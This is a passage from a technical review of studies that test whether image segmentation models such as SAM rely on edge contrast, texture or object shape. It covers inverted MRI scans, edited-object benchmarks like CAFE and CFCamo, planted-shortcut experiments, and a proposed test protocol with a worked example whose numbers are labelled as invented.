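The simplest edit is to turn the image into a negative, which doesn't require an image generator. *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images* (2017) defines a negative by replacing each pixel value x with 1 − x, where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. A step from 0.2 to 0.7 becomes a step from 0.8 to 0.3, so every edge keeps its place and strength. A lower score on the negative would mean that the model, like the dark-pixel rule in the disc example, depends on particular brightness values or on which side of an edge is brighter.

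In *Improve Cross-Modality Segmentation by Treating T1-Weighted MRI Images as Inverted CT Scans*, Häntze, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran TotalSegmentator, a model trained on CT scans, on MRI scans of 100 patients with kidney cancer. Bone is bright in CT and dark in MRI, so they also ran the model on negatives of the MRI scans. They used two common types of MRI, T1 and T2, which give tissues different brightness. The table gives the average Dice score for 24 structures in the abdomen. Dice is twice the overlap of two masks divided by the sum of their sizes, so a Dice of 0.80 corresponds to an IoU of 0.67.

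| Scan | Original | Negative | Negative with black surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| T2 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Inverting the brightness of the T1 scans raised TotalSegmentator's score from 0.04 to 0.28 without moving any edges. The inversion also turned the air around the patient white, and making it black again raised the score to 0.53. Scores improved even for organs in the centre of the body. Edges alone are therefore not enough for TotalSegmentator. However, the model has to name each organ, so it may have failed to identify organs that it could have outlined. The exact scores are also less reliable because another program drew the reference masks for the organs.

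MRI can also produce such pairs without editing. *Reverse Imaging for Wide-spectrum Generalization of Cardiac MRI Segmentation* (Zhao, Kellman and colleagues, 2025) used a scanning method that records each slice of the heart 11 times while the contrast between blood and muscle changes and even reverses. The paper tested nnU-Net, a standard medical segmentation network, after training it on a different type of heart scan. On 131 slices from 49 people, the network's average Dice for the left ventricle was 0.40, and it did particularly badly when the contrast was reversed.

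The team then estimated the magnetic properties of the tissue in each training scan and used the physics of MRI to calculate how the same heart would look under other settings. Training on these simulated scans raised the Dice to 0.92. The test images therefore contained enough information to segment the heart, and the network's dependence on brightness came largely from its training data. *Local Intensity Order Transformation for Robust Curvilinear Object Segmentation* (2022) reports a similar weakness in networks that segment thin, curved structures, whose accuracy drops greatly when the contrast of an image changes slightly.

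None of these experiments tested a Segment Anything model on photographs. Reversal can't show whether a model needs strong contrast, because it leaves the strength of every edge unchanged. To test that, researchers would have to make the object and its background nearly equal in brightness, leaving just enough of an outline for people to see the object.

### Replacing the background

In *ObjectCompose*, Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024) kept the object and used an image generator to paint a new background around it. They chose 1,127 COCO photographs in which the objects stood out clearly, then tested Mask R-CNN. The table gives its mask average precision in per cent.

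| Background | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 |
| Generated from a description of the original scene | 44.8 |
| Generated with a striking colour | 45.1 |
| Generated with a strong texture | 43.1 |
| Optimised to mislead a classifier | 34.9 |

The textured background lowered the score by 13.2 points, but a generated background that matched the description of the original scene lowered it by 11.5. Most of the loss therefore came from generating a new background, not from its texture. One possible reason is that the generator may have added extra objects, and average precision penalises a model for finding objects that the annotations leave out. Theodoridis and colleagues restyled the existing background instead of replacing it and found almost no loss on large objects.

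A new background also changes the contrast along the object's edge, even if every pixel of the object stays the same. A lower score could therefore come from the unfamiliar background or from weaker contrast. Researchers could separate these causes by choosing new backgrounds that match the old one in brightness and colour next to the object.

*Red-Teaming Segment Anything Model* (2024) compares SAM's largest masks on street scenes before and after a simulated change of weather or style. It uses SAM's masks on the original images as the reference, so it measures how stable the masks are rather than how accurate. A model that made the same mistake in both versions would still get a perfect score of 1. The paper notes that restyling could change the correct masks, but treats this as a minor concern.

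### Repainting the object

In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of an object's surface by changing the colour or material of the largest object in each photograph. In other versions, they changed the weather or artistic style of the whole image. Their editing method, Gen4Seg, keeps the layout fixed so that the original mask still applies. As a control, they passed each photograph through the image generator without asking for a change. The table gives the average mIoU of 13 semantic segmentation models on two sets of photographs.

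| Version | Pascal VOC | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.844 | 0.446 |
| Regenerated without an edit | 0.832 | 0.439 |
| New colour | 0.805 | 0.419 |
| New material | 0.600 | 0.392 |
| New weather | 0.796 | 0.375 |
| New style | 0.762 | 0.356 |

The effect of an edit is best measured against the regenerated images, since these also contain the generator's traces. On Pascal VOC, changing the material lowered the score by 0.232, and changing the colour lowered it by only 0.027. Yin, Li and colleagues conclude that all models are most vulnerable to changes of material, and suggest that sensitivity to texture is the reason. On COCO-Stuff, however, changing the weather or style lowered the average score more than changing the material did. Changing the material lowered the score more than changing the colour on both datasets.

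An earlier study by the same group, *Benchmarking Segmentation Models with Mask-Preserved Attribute Editing* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2024), tested dependence on contrast more directly by also changing the pattern on objects. Stripes lowered the average mIoU of 11 models by 0.080 and dots by 0.090, compared with 0.197 for wood and 0.312 for paper. Stripes and dots add strong edges inside an object, so a model that followed only contrast should have broken the object into pieces. The fairly small loss is evidence that these models don't rely on contrast alone.

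The larger drop with new materials is harder to interpret, because a paper bus may be hard to classify, and mIoU counts a correct outline with the wrong class as an error.

### CAFE: the right outline with the wrong name

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Concepts*, examined the name and the outline separately. Their benchmark, CAFE, is for models that find objects from a phrase, such as SAM 3. Each of its 2,146 images contains an edited object with a fixed mask, one phrase that describes the object correctly and one misleading phrase. There are three kinds of edit:

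- *Superficial mimicry* (1,111 images) changes the surface. For example, a suitcase gets a giraffe's markings, so "suitcase" is correct and "giraffe" is misleading.
- *Context conflict* (593 images) changes the setting. A teddy bear sits in the snow, and the misleading phrase is "polar bear".
- *Ontological conflict* (442 images) changes the material. An aeroplane becomes a cloud with the same shape, so "cloud" is correct and "real airplane" is misleading.

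The team used Gemini 3 to write the editing instructions and an image generator to carry them out. People discarded all but 4.4% of the 48,423 edited images because the object no longer fitted its mask or the edit made little sense. At least two of three reviewers approved each image that was kept.

A model accepts a phrase if its confidence reaches a threshold, which is 0.5 for SAM 3. If it accepts the misleading phrase and its mask has an IoU of at least 0.3 with the true mask, it found the edited object but accepted the wrong name for it. If the IoU is lower, it marked the wrong region. The table shows how often each model accepted the misleading phrase. The last column counts only the cases where the mask was on the edited object.

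| Model | Surface | Setting | Material | All images | All images, mask on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 10.3% | 7.9% | 66.3% | 21.2% | 20.5% |
| YOLO-World | 18.7% | 70.5% | 89.6% | 47.6% | 38.9% |
| OpenSeeD | 1.1% | 4.7% | 63.3% | 14.9% | 14.1% |
| Grounded SAM 2 | 90.5% | 98.1% | 99.3% | 94.5% | 83.4% |
| OWLv2 with SAM | 7.0% | 25.5% | 62.7% | 23.6% | 20.1% |
| SAM 3 with GPT-5.5 | 8.1% | 12.0% | 29.2% | 13.5% | 11.9% |

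Nearly all of SAM 3's errors were on the edited object, and this hardly changed when Liang and colleagues raised the required IoU from 0.3 to 0.7. SAM 3 had therefore outlined the object fairly well but accepted the wrong name for it. Grounded SAM 2 handles naming and outlining separately by design. One model finds a box for the phrase, and SAM 2 outlines the object inside without receiving the phrase. In the last row, GPT-5.5 uses SAM 3 as a tool and can reject its masks. This more than halved errors on material edits but increased errors when the setting changed.

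CAFE provides little evidence about whether the outline comes from contrast or from object structure. A suitcase with giraffe markings still contrasts with the floor, so a model that followed that contrast could also return the correct mask.

The results are more informative about how SAM 3 matches names to objects. SAM 3 accepted the misleading phrase for 10.3% of images after a surface edit, where the phrase fits the object's texture, and for 66.3% after a material edit, where it fits the object's shape. This difference suggests that SAM 3 relies more on shape than on surface when it matches a name, although Liang and colleagues treat both kinds of error as failures to understand the concept.

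The material result also depends on the word "real". Liang and colleagues added it because "airplane" alone could reasonably describe a cloud shaped like one. SAM 3 was built for short noun phrases and may largely ignore words such as "real", "living" and "functional". Material edits account for about 65% of SAM 3's errors but only 21% of the images. On the other 1,704 images, SAM 3 accepted the misleading phrase 9.5% of the time.

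CAFE pairs two phrases with one edited image, so its error rates don't measure the effect of the edit itself. We would also need to know how often SAM 3 returns a mask for "giraffe" in the original photograph of the suitcase. *Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning* (2025) compares two images, but it replaces the object, for example a blue bus with a yellow taxi. It therefore tests whether a model prompted for the bus correctly returns no mask once the bus is gone.

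### CFCamo: removing the target

The usual camouflage tests have no images without a target. In *CFCamo*, Li, Yoshie and Ieiri (2026) created such images by removing the target from 2,352 test images in CAMO, CHAMELEON and COD10K. They used ObjectClear, an object-removal model, to fill the area of the true mask with plausible background.

The tested vision-language models output either a box or a statement that nothing is camouflaged. SAM 2.1 can then turn a box into a mask. A pair counts as correct if the model gives a box for the original image and none for the edited one. The table shows the results on COD10K.

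| Model | Box on original | Reports no target after removal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seg-R1-7B | 81.2% | 62.1% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, without special training | 73.9% | 88.7% | 64.6% |
| CFCamo | 94.0% | 94.2% | 88.2% |
| CFCamo, trained without target-free images | 99.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

Seg-R1-7B, an earlier model trained to find camouflaged objects, marked something in 38% of the target-free images, even though the prompt allowed it to report that there was no target. CFCamo starts from Qwen3-VL-4B and trains on pairs of original and target-free images. One part of its reward compares the two answers. It gives 4 points if both are correct, 0 if the model answers both images the same way, such as by marking something in each, and −3 if both are wrong.

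The model in the last row, trained without target-free images, marked something in almost every image. Yet its S-measure on the ordinary COD10K test was 0.879, slightly higher than the full CFCamo model's 0.875, so the usual tests can fail to detect this problem.

The score for pairs doesn't check whether the box on the original image is in the right place. ObjectClear made the target-free images for both training and testing, so CFCamo may have learned to recognise the traces ObjectClear leaves. Li and colleagues leave the effect of these images' quality to future work. One check would be to test CFCamo on COD10K's real background photographs. Another would be to use ObjectClear on a patch beside the animal. If CFCamo then returned no target, it would be reacting to the traces.

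### Seams, side effects and changed answers

An edit can leave a seam that creates new contrast around the object. Suppose the background has a brightness of 70 and the object 50. An editor lightens the object to 68 but leaves a thin rim at 50. Brightness still changes by 20 at the outline, so a model that follows contrast can trace it, and we might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't rely on contrast. Yin, Liang and colleagues (2024) warn that pasting the original background back around an edited object creates many such artefacts at its boundary.

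The regenerated images in the 2026 study control for the generator's general traces, which lowered mIoU by only about 0.01. But changing only the object can create a seam that an image regenerated without an edit may not have. A closer control would edit an object-shaped patch of plain background and check whether the model marks it. Researchers could also measure the contrast along the object's outline before and after each edit.

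Yin, Li and colleagues also filter out suspect pixels. They run a separate segmentation model on the edited image and ignore any pixel where its error is more than twice or less than half its average error for that class on real photographs. This removes many artefacts near boundaries, but a successful edit can also cause large errors. The filter may therefore discard some of the evidence the test is meant to collect, especially at the object's edge, where a model that follows contrast would probably make errors.

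Edits also tend to change more than one cue. Yin, Li and colleagues acknowledge that asking for a wooden object may also turn it brown. A version painted brown without wood grain would show how much of the effect comes from colour. *Alterbute* (2026), which presents its own image editor, reports that other editors often fail to make the requested change or to preserve the object's identity.

Malik and colleagues checked whether edits had damaged the object by hiding the background in both the original and edited images. With images from LANCE, an earlier editing method, seven classifiers averaged 84.35% accuracy on the original objects and 71.57% on the edited ones. Since the background was hidden, the drop must have come from changes to the object itself, so LANCE images can't isolate the effect of a new background.

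Changing an object's material can also change its correct label. Gen4Seg keeps the original class, so a model has to label a stone dog "dog". CAFE would treat the same object as a sculpture and count "living dog" as wrong. Its rules reject many material edits, such as an ice table or a marble toilet, because the edited object is still a table or a toilet. Asking several people to name each edited object would show where the correct label is in doubt. To test only the outline, researchers can avoid the problem by prompting the model with a box, because the stone dog and the living one have the same mask.

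## How well the tests detect a shortcut, and how to design a better one

A test for a shortcut can miss it in a model that has it, or detect it in a model that doesn't. To measure how often each error happens, researchers need models already known to have or lack the shortcut. They can't use SAM 2 for this because nobody knows for certain what it follows.

Researchers can check whether a test detects shortcuts by planting one. They train one model on images with an added cue that gives away the answer, and a control model on images where the same cue is unrelated to the answer. A good test flags the first model but not the control.

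A test can miss models that have the shortcut or flag models that don't, and both error rates matter. Suppose 100 of 200 models follow contrast instead of the object, and a test flags 90% of those 100 but also 40% of the other 100. It flags 90 models correctly and 40 wrongly, so almost a third of the flagged models don't have the shortcut.

### Heat maps and a hospital tag

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in image classifiers to test whether explanation methods reveal them. In one task, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate bone age. To confirm that the network had learned the shortcut, they added the tag to X-rays it had assigned to another age group and counted how often its prediction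 changed to "pre-puberty". They called a network a shortcut model if this happened more than 85% of the time, and a normal model if it happened less than 10% of the time for every planted cue.

Many explanation methods produce a heat map of the pixels that influenced an answer. For a shortcut model, the ideal map would highlight only the tag. On bone-age X-rays, the shortcut models' maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to this ideal, depending on the method, where 1 means identical. The normal models' maps scored 0.46 to 0.61, even though those models ignored the tag. On photographs of dogs with a planted tag, the shortcut models' maps scored 0.71 to 0.88 and the normal models' maps scored 0.73 to 0.81, so the maps hardly separated the two kinds of model.

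Adebayo and colleagues also planted a blurred background, and the heat maps did not reliably reveal it. Contrast along an object's edge is probably more like the blur than the tag, because a heat map that highlights the edge could mean the model follows either contrast or shape.

In the same study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a classifier for use. Those who had not heard about possible shortcuts did not clearly reject the shortcut models with any explanation method. Among those who had, only people using TCAV rejected the shortcut models. TCAV measures how much a concept chosen by the user affects the classifier's answer. The explanation methods work best when someone already suspects the right cue.

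### Planted textures in image classifiers

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared cue conflict with cue suppression on the same planted shortcut. They laid one of ten textures over each photograph in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. During training, the texture matched the image's class with a set probability. At 10% the texture carried no information about the class, and at 100% it always identified the class.

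Six of the seven sets of features came from pretrained networks, including convolutional networks, transformers, DINOv2 and a version of CLIP. The seventh was raw pixels. The networks were left unchanged, and only a simple classifier was trained on the features. The table gives averages over all seven sets.

| Texture matches class in training | Same match as in training, accuracy | Conflict, accuracy | Conflict, chose texture | Texture removed, accuracy | Object suppressed, chose texture |
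|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no information) | 0.579 | 0.569 | 0.049 | 0.659 | 0.107 |
| 50% | 0.840 | 0.508 | 0.183 | 0.657 | 0.358 |
| 75% | 0.913 | 0.449 | 0.293 | 0.627 | 0.480 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.114 | 0.855 | 0.356 | 0.837 |

The 10% row is the control. These classifiers have no planted shortcut, but they got only 57% of the conflict images right, partly because the texture hides some of the object. That accuracy alone could lead us to conclude wrongly that they rely on texture. However, they chose the texture's class on only 4.9% of the images, close to the 4.8% (0.431/9) expected if their errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes.

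Removing the texture was a much less sensitive test. As the match rose from 10% to 75%, accuracy on the texture-free images fell only from 0.659 to 0.627, while the share of conflict images classified by texture rose from 5% to 29%. A classifier that has learned both cues can still use the object when the texture is removed, so cue suppression can miss a shortcut that cue conflict reveals. The scores that Heinert and colleagues calculated for segmentation models have this weakness because they come from suppression alone.

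With the object suppressed, the classifiers chose the texture's class on 48% of images at a 75% match, so this test also revealed the planted cue. But it shows only that texture is enough when there is little else to use.

The figures also depend on how strongly the texture covers the photograph. With a 75% match, the share of texture choices in conflict images rose from 19% for the faintest overlay to 34% for the strongest. Any cut-off for flagging a model must therefore be based on controls tested with the same images.

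Accuracy on images like the training images did not reveal the shortcut. One classifier built on a vision transformer scored 0.894 on such images and 0.725 on conflict images. Another, which Park and colleagues trained on degraded photographs whose texture always matched the class, scored 0.891 on images like its training images but 0.037 on conflict images.

In another experiment, Park and colleagues trained whole networks instead of only a final classifier. Networks trained on uninformative textures classified 7% of conflict images by texture. After one pass through training images with a fully informative texture, they classified 83% by texture. A test result for SAM may therefore not hold for a fine-tuned version.

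### The object alone and the shortcut alone

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. They then tested each classifier on images that contained only the clothing and on images that contained only the shortcut. Their score is the difference between the two accuracies:

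foreground preference = accuracy on object alone − accuracy on shortcut alone

The score did not flag the control, a ResNet-18 trained without an informative shortcut. It flagged the networks trained with the corner square at every strength, even when the square matched the class only half the time. It clearly flagged the background and colour shortcuts only when they matched the class 95% of the time. At 50%, those networks still did better on the clothing alone.

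A positive foreground preference does not rule out a shortcut. Suppose a network correctly classifies 80% of clothing-only images and 50% of background-only images. Its foreground preference is +30 points, but guessing among ten classes would be right only 10% of the time, so the network has learned something from the background. Comparing each accuracy with chance would reveal this.

Dembinsky and colleagues also trained networks to produce heat maps that concentrate on the object. This increased the share of heat on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images with a random shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Adding training images with the background removed raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. A heat map that covers the object is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on the object.

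A network can also pass a test because its preprocessing removed the cue. *Look at What Matters* (2026), a study of grading diabetic eye disease, added markers to images to indicate severity in training, then reversed their meaning in testing. When the markers were outside the retina, two methods' scores for agreement with the true grades fell by 0.157 to 0.220, while the score for the study's own method hardly changed. The study links that difference to a mask that excludes the area around the retina. Every method was vulnerable when the markers were inside the retina.

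### The few known cases in segmentation

Studies with a known shortcut are rare in segmentation. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) describes two shortcuts in medical images that the researchers had not planted. One was in fetal ultrasound scans, on which clinicians write text and place calipers, small marks used to measure a structure. A network trained on these scans did worse when the researchers painted over the marks. Its average Dice fell from 0.77 to 0.71 for the head, and by 0.02 to 0.04 for the abdomen, femur and cervix.

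Painting over the marks could have left traces that lowered the scores. Screen recordings gave the team a better comparison because they contain the same frame with and without the marks, which the sonographer adds after freezing the picture. The network's masks should be the same for both versions, but the average Dice between them ranged from 0.82 to 0.95 across the four views. A network trained on scans without marks scored between 0.95 and 0.99. The marks hide the same pixels from both networks, so hidden pixels can't explain most of the first network's instability.

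The other shortcut was position. In a standard set of skin photographs, the lesion is usually near the centre. Convolutional networks often add a border of zeros around the image, which lets them detect which pixels are near the edge. A U-Net trained on these photographs learned to treat such pixels as background and failed on lesions near the edge. Training on randomly cropped photographs fixed this. A test of shape against texture would have missed this shortcut, because the network was using neither.

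Developers have begun to guard against such shortcuts. *OvAi Focus* (2026) describes an ultrasound product that crops each scan to the beam before outlining the ovaries, because its model could learn to use the text and settings displayed around the beam as a shortcut. Cropping would not remove caliper marks placed on the organ.

Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, created a shortcut by pairing one handwritten digit with one background texture in the training images. The networks' IoU for that digit fell on images without the pairing. The team then tested whether explanation methods could detect the shortcut, using networks trained with and without it. Two gradient-based methods did not detect it reliably. Integrated gradients detected it but also gave high values for digits that had no paired texture. The team's own method,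 which searches for the smallest part of the background that the network needs to keep its prediction, distinguished the paired digit from the others. It placed over 90% of its highlighted background in the half of the image with the paired texture, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

In *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026) deliberately correlated the kind of bird with the background. In the biased training set, 95% of landbirds appeared on land and 95% of waterbirds on water. In the control set, each kind appeared equally often on both. They measured the share of true bird pixels that a network labelled as the wrong kind of bird and the share it missed.

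For a U-Net with a ResNet-50 encoder, the bias raised the share with the wrong label from 5.7% to 12.6%, but the share missed rose only from 2.6% to 4.0%. The shortcut therefore changed the label more than the mask. In the experiment with cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, wrong labels increased in six of the eight combinations of network and training method. Neither experiment shows how the bias would affect a model such as SAM 2, which doesn't label objects.

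Achara and colleagues also tested networks on the background alone by filling the bird with a single neutral colour. The networks still found the bird's region with an IoU of about 0.80 or more, and they took this as evidence that the background is enough to locate the bird. But the filled area has exactly the bird's outline, so the networks may have traced that outline. Removing the background likewise gives the object a new edge. Tests with the object alone or the background alone therefore suit classification better than segmentation.

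*Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026) found a shortcut in object detection, where a model draws boxes instead of masks. Annotators had drawn the boxes at inconsistent scales, and the model used scale as a clue. The study retrained the detector after changing only the scale of the boxes, and used a placebo control to check that the effect was specific to that change.

None of these segmentation studies planted contrast at the object's edge, and none tested a SAM model. The closest precedent is Zhang and Mazurowski's polygon experiment. It clearly distinguished networks trained with a texture cue from those trained without one, but it covered only U-Nets, synthetic images and texture.

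### Do the tests agree?

If two tests measure the same bias, they should rank models in a similar order. Heinert and colleagues checked this for 43 image classifiers. They kept the same texture-free images for the shape half of their score and tried five ways of making the texture half. The table gives each version's rank correlation with the original cue-conflict score.

| How the texture images were made | Correlation with cue-conflict score | Average accuracy on texture images |
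|---|---|---|
| Irregular cells, filled from random positions | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Original minus its texture-free version | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| The same difference, cut into shuffled squares | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Shuffled squares | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Shuffled diamonds | −0.30 | 0.34 |

Changing the shape of the shuffled pieces turned strong agreement with the cue-conflict score into weak disagreement. Heinert and colleagues attribute the result for diamonds to their difficulty, since even classifiers with a known texture bias did badly on them. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the shuffled squares were much easier than the shuffled difference images but agreed less with the cue-conflict score.

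The correlation of 0.91 is also weaker evidence than it seems. Accuracy on the texture-free images alone had a correlation of 0.93, so the texture half added nothing to the agreement. The irregular cells were also the best of five candidates, so selection may have inflated their correlation.

The team also made ten new kinds of cue-conflict image by blending or adding the texture-free version of one photograph and the texture version of another. Depending on the kind of image, the correlation between the new scores and the original score ranged from −0.41 to 0.49, so tests with the same logic can rank models very differently when their images differ. Removing the background texture from the original images also substantially raised the shape-bias scores of 86 networks that Doshi and colleagues tested, much as Wolff and Wolff found for ResNet-50.

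Matching the original score would not prove a test right, because Kim and colleagues found that people often can't agree on which texture those images contain.

### Do the scores predict anything?

A score could still be useful if it predicted how a model behaves on other images. Heinert and colleagues compared several measures with the share of performance that models keep under image corruptions: lower contrast, noise, blur, the removal of large-scale brightness differences, and a distortion called phase noise. Besides the shape-bias score, they calculated a robustness metric:

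R = (Q_S + Q_T) / (2 × Q_O)

Here Q_S, Q_T and Q_O are the model's performance on the texture-free, shuffled and original images. The table gives rank correlations with average robustness, and the shuffled images use 32 irregular cells. The cue-conflict score exists only for classifiers.

| Measure | Classifiers | Segmentation, Cityscapes | Segmentation, ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness metric R | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
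| Performance on texture-free images | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Cue-conflict score | 0.79 | – | – |
| Shape-bias score from cue decomposition | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Performance on original images | – | 0.50 | 0.72 |

For classifiers, R was the best predictor of the four and the shape-bias score was the worst. For the 23 segmentation models, this order reversed, and R was a worse predictor than plain mIoU on original images. So a measure that works for classifiers may not work for segmentation. Performance on texture-free images was a good predictor in both tasks and is simpler than either combined score.

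R is the share of performance that survives two image alterations, which partly explains why it correlates with the share that survives five others. The texture-free images also look somewhat like blurred ones. On Cityscapes, performance on them correlated at 0.90 with robustness to blur, but at −0.13 with robustness to the removal of large-scale brightness differences. The correlation with robustness to lower contrast, the corruption most relevant here, was 0.86 on Cityscapes but only 0.31 on ADE20K.

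None of these corruptions creates a case where following contrast would produce a different mask from following the object. A model could stay accurate under noise and blur and still end its mask at a strong edge inside an object, so a test could predict robustness without detecting that shortcut.

### A test protocol

The weaknesses of the existing tests suggest a design that combines several kinds of image and checks itself on models with known shortcuts.

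1. *Define two masks for each conflict.* Choose what counts as the object, such as everything that moves together when pushed. Then mark the region that a model would return if it followed the competing cue. The two masks should differ enough that a single answer can't match both.
2. *Make several versions of each scene.* Start with an ordinary photograph. In the suppressed version, bring the object's brightness and colour close to the background's, but leave a faint outline. In the conflicting versions, add a strong edge or a texture border across the object. In the target-free version, remove the object but leave something else with strong contrast. Include unedited and placebo versions to detect editing artefacts, and vary the object's position so that it isn't always in the centre.
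3. *Fix the prompts.* Use the same box for every version in which the object is present. A box around the whole object makes half of it a wrong answer, while a click leaves this open. Test clicks separately, and keep all the candidate masks. For target-free images, use a phrase and a model that can return no mask, after checking that the phrase works on the ordinary photograph.
4. *Add baselines.* Give people the same prompts and a fixed time, and score their masks in the same way. Also run simple rules, such as filling the box or splitting it into light and dark pixels. If people fail, the image may lack the necessary information. If a simple rule succeeds, the image can't show that a model does anything more.
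5. *Score each cue separately.* Report how often a model returns the object, how often it returns the competing region, and how often it returns neither. A ratio hides the last group. For models that name objects, separate wrong names from wrong outlines, as Achara and colleagues do.
6. *Plant the shortcut.* Train copies of one network on images where the strongest edge always surrounds the target. Train control copies on images where strong edges are just as common but don't indicate the target. Check what each copy learned on separate images, then set the cut-off for flagging a model before testing SAM.

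Synthetic images are the easiest way to control the training data. Researchers could start from two-texture images like those Zhang, Konz and colleagues made for tree-like objects, and add a brightness edge or a texture border across each object. The single-cue networks of Mütze and colleagues would be useful extra controls, because we know which cues were available during their training. Mütze and colleagues also suggest testing existing networks on images that combine the separated cues so that they conflict.

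### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose we test two models, A and B, on 200 photographs of household objects. The numbers in this example are invented. In one conflict, black paint covers half of each object. In the other, half of each object has a new texture with the same average brightness. The competing mask is the altered half, which has an IoU of 0.5 with the whole object. We count an answer as "whole" or "half" if its IoU with that mask is at least 0.8, so no answer can count as both. In the target-free images, the object is gone but a black patch remains.

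We also train ten copies of a network with a planted brightness shortcut, ten with a planted texture shortcut, and ten controls. The table gives their averages.

| | Ordinary, IoU | Faint outline, IoU | Black half: whole / half | New texture: whole / half | Target gone: returns a mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.64 | 21% / 68% | 80% / 9% | 44% |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.62 | 85% / 6% | 82% / 8% | 7% |
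| People | 0.93 | 0.81 | 96% / 1% | 95% / 2% | 2% |
| Light–dark rule | 0.84 | 0.31 | 2% / 94% | 61% / 3% | 100% |
| Planted brightness | 0.90 | 0.58 | 12% / 79% | 77% / 10% | 52% |
| Planted texture | 0.90 | 0.66 | 83% / 7% | 15% / 74% | 9% |
| Controls | 0.89 | 0.70 | 87% / 5% | 84% / 7% | 6% |

Ordinary IoU can't distinguish A from B, and the simple rule's score of 0.84 shows that these photographs are easy to segment. The faint outlines don't distinguish the models either. Model A loses 0.26 and B loses 0.28, compared with 0.12 for people, so both models depend on contrast more than people do. Researchers who used only suppression might conclude that B has the greater problem.

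The painted-object test separates model A from model B. Suppose the copies with a planted brightness shortcut returned the black half in 61–88% of images, and the controls did so in 1–11%. We would then set the cut-off halfway between these ranges, at 36%. Model A's 68% is well above the cut-off, even with a margin of error of about 6 points for 200 images, and model B's 6% is well below it. Model A also masks the leftover black patch far more often than B does when the target is gone. But the two models handle the new texture about equally well, so we would call A's shortcut brightness contrast, not texture.

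Ten copies are still a small sample. If the test caught only 74% of models with this shortcut, it would still catch all ten copies about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). More copies, with different architectures and weaker planted shortcuts, would reduce this uncertainty.

Results like A's would be evidence that segmentation models follow contrast. If a model returned the retextured half instead, that would be evidence that it depends on texture. Results like B's would be evidence that models follow object structure, but only if they also held for unfamiliar shapes and partly hidden objects. Otherwise, B might have learned only a narrow rule, such as marking any closed, round shape.

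The test should also vary the strength of the paint's edge. Suppose B returned the black half in 6% of images when that edge was three times as strong as the object's outline, and in 50% when it was ten times as strong. B's output would then depend on both contrast and other cues, so neither "follows objects" nor "follows contrast" would describe it accurately.

Other results would suggest that the test is inconclusive. The scores for the planted copies and the controls might overlap, or people might often select the black half themselves. The verdict might also reverse when the box changes slightly but the object and its edges stay the same.
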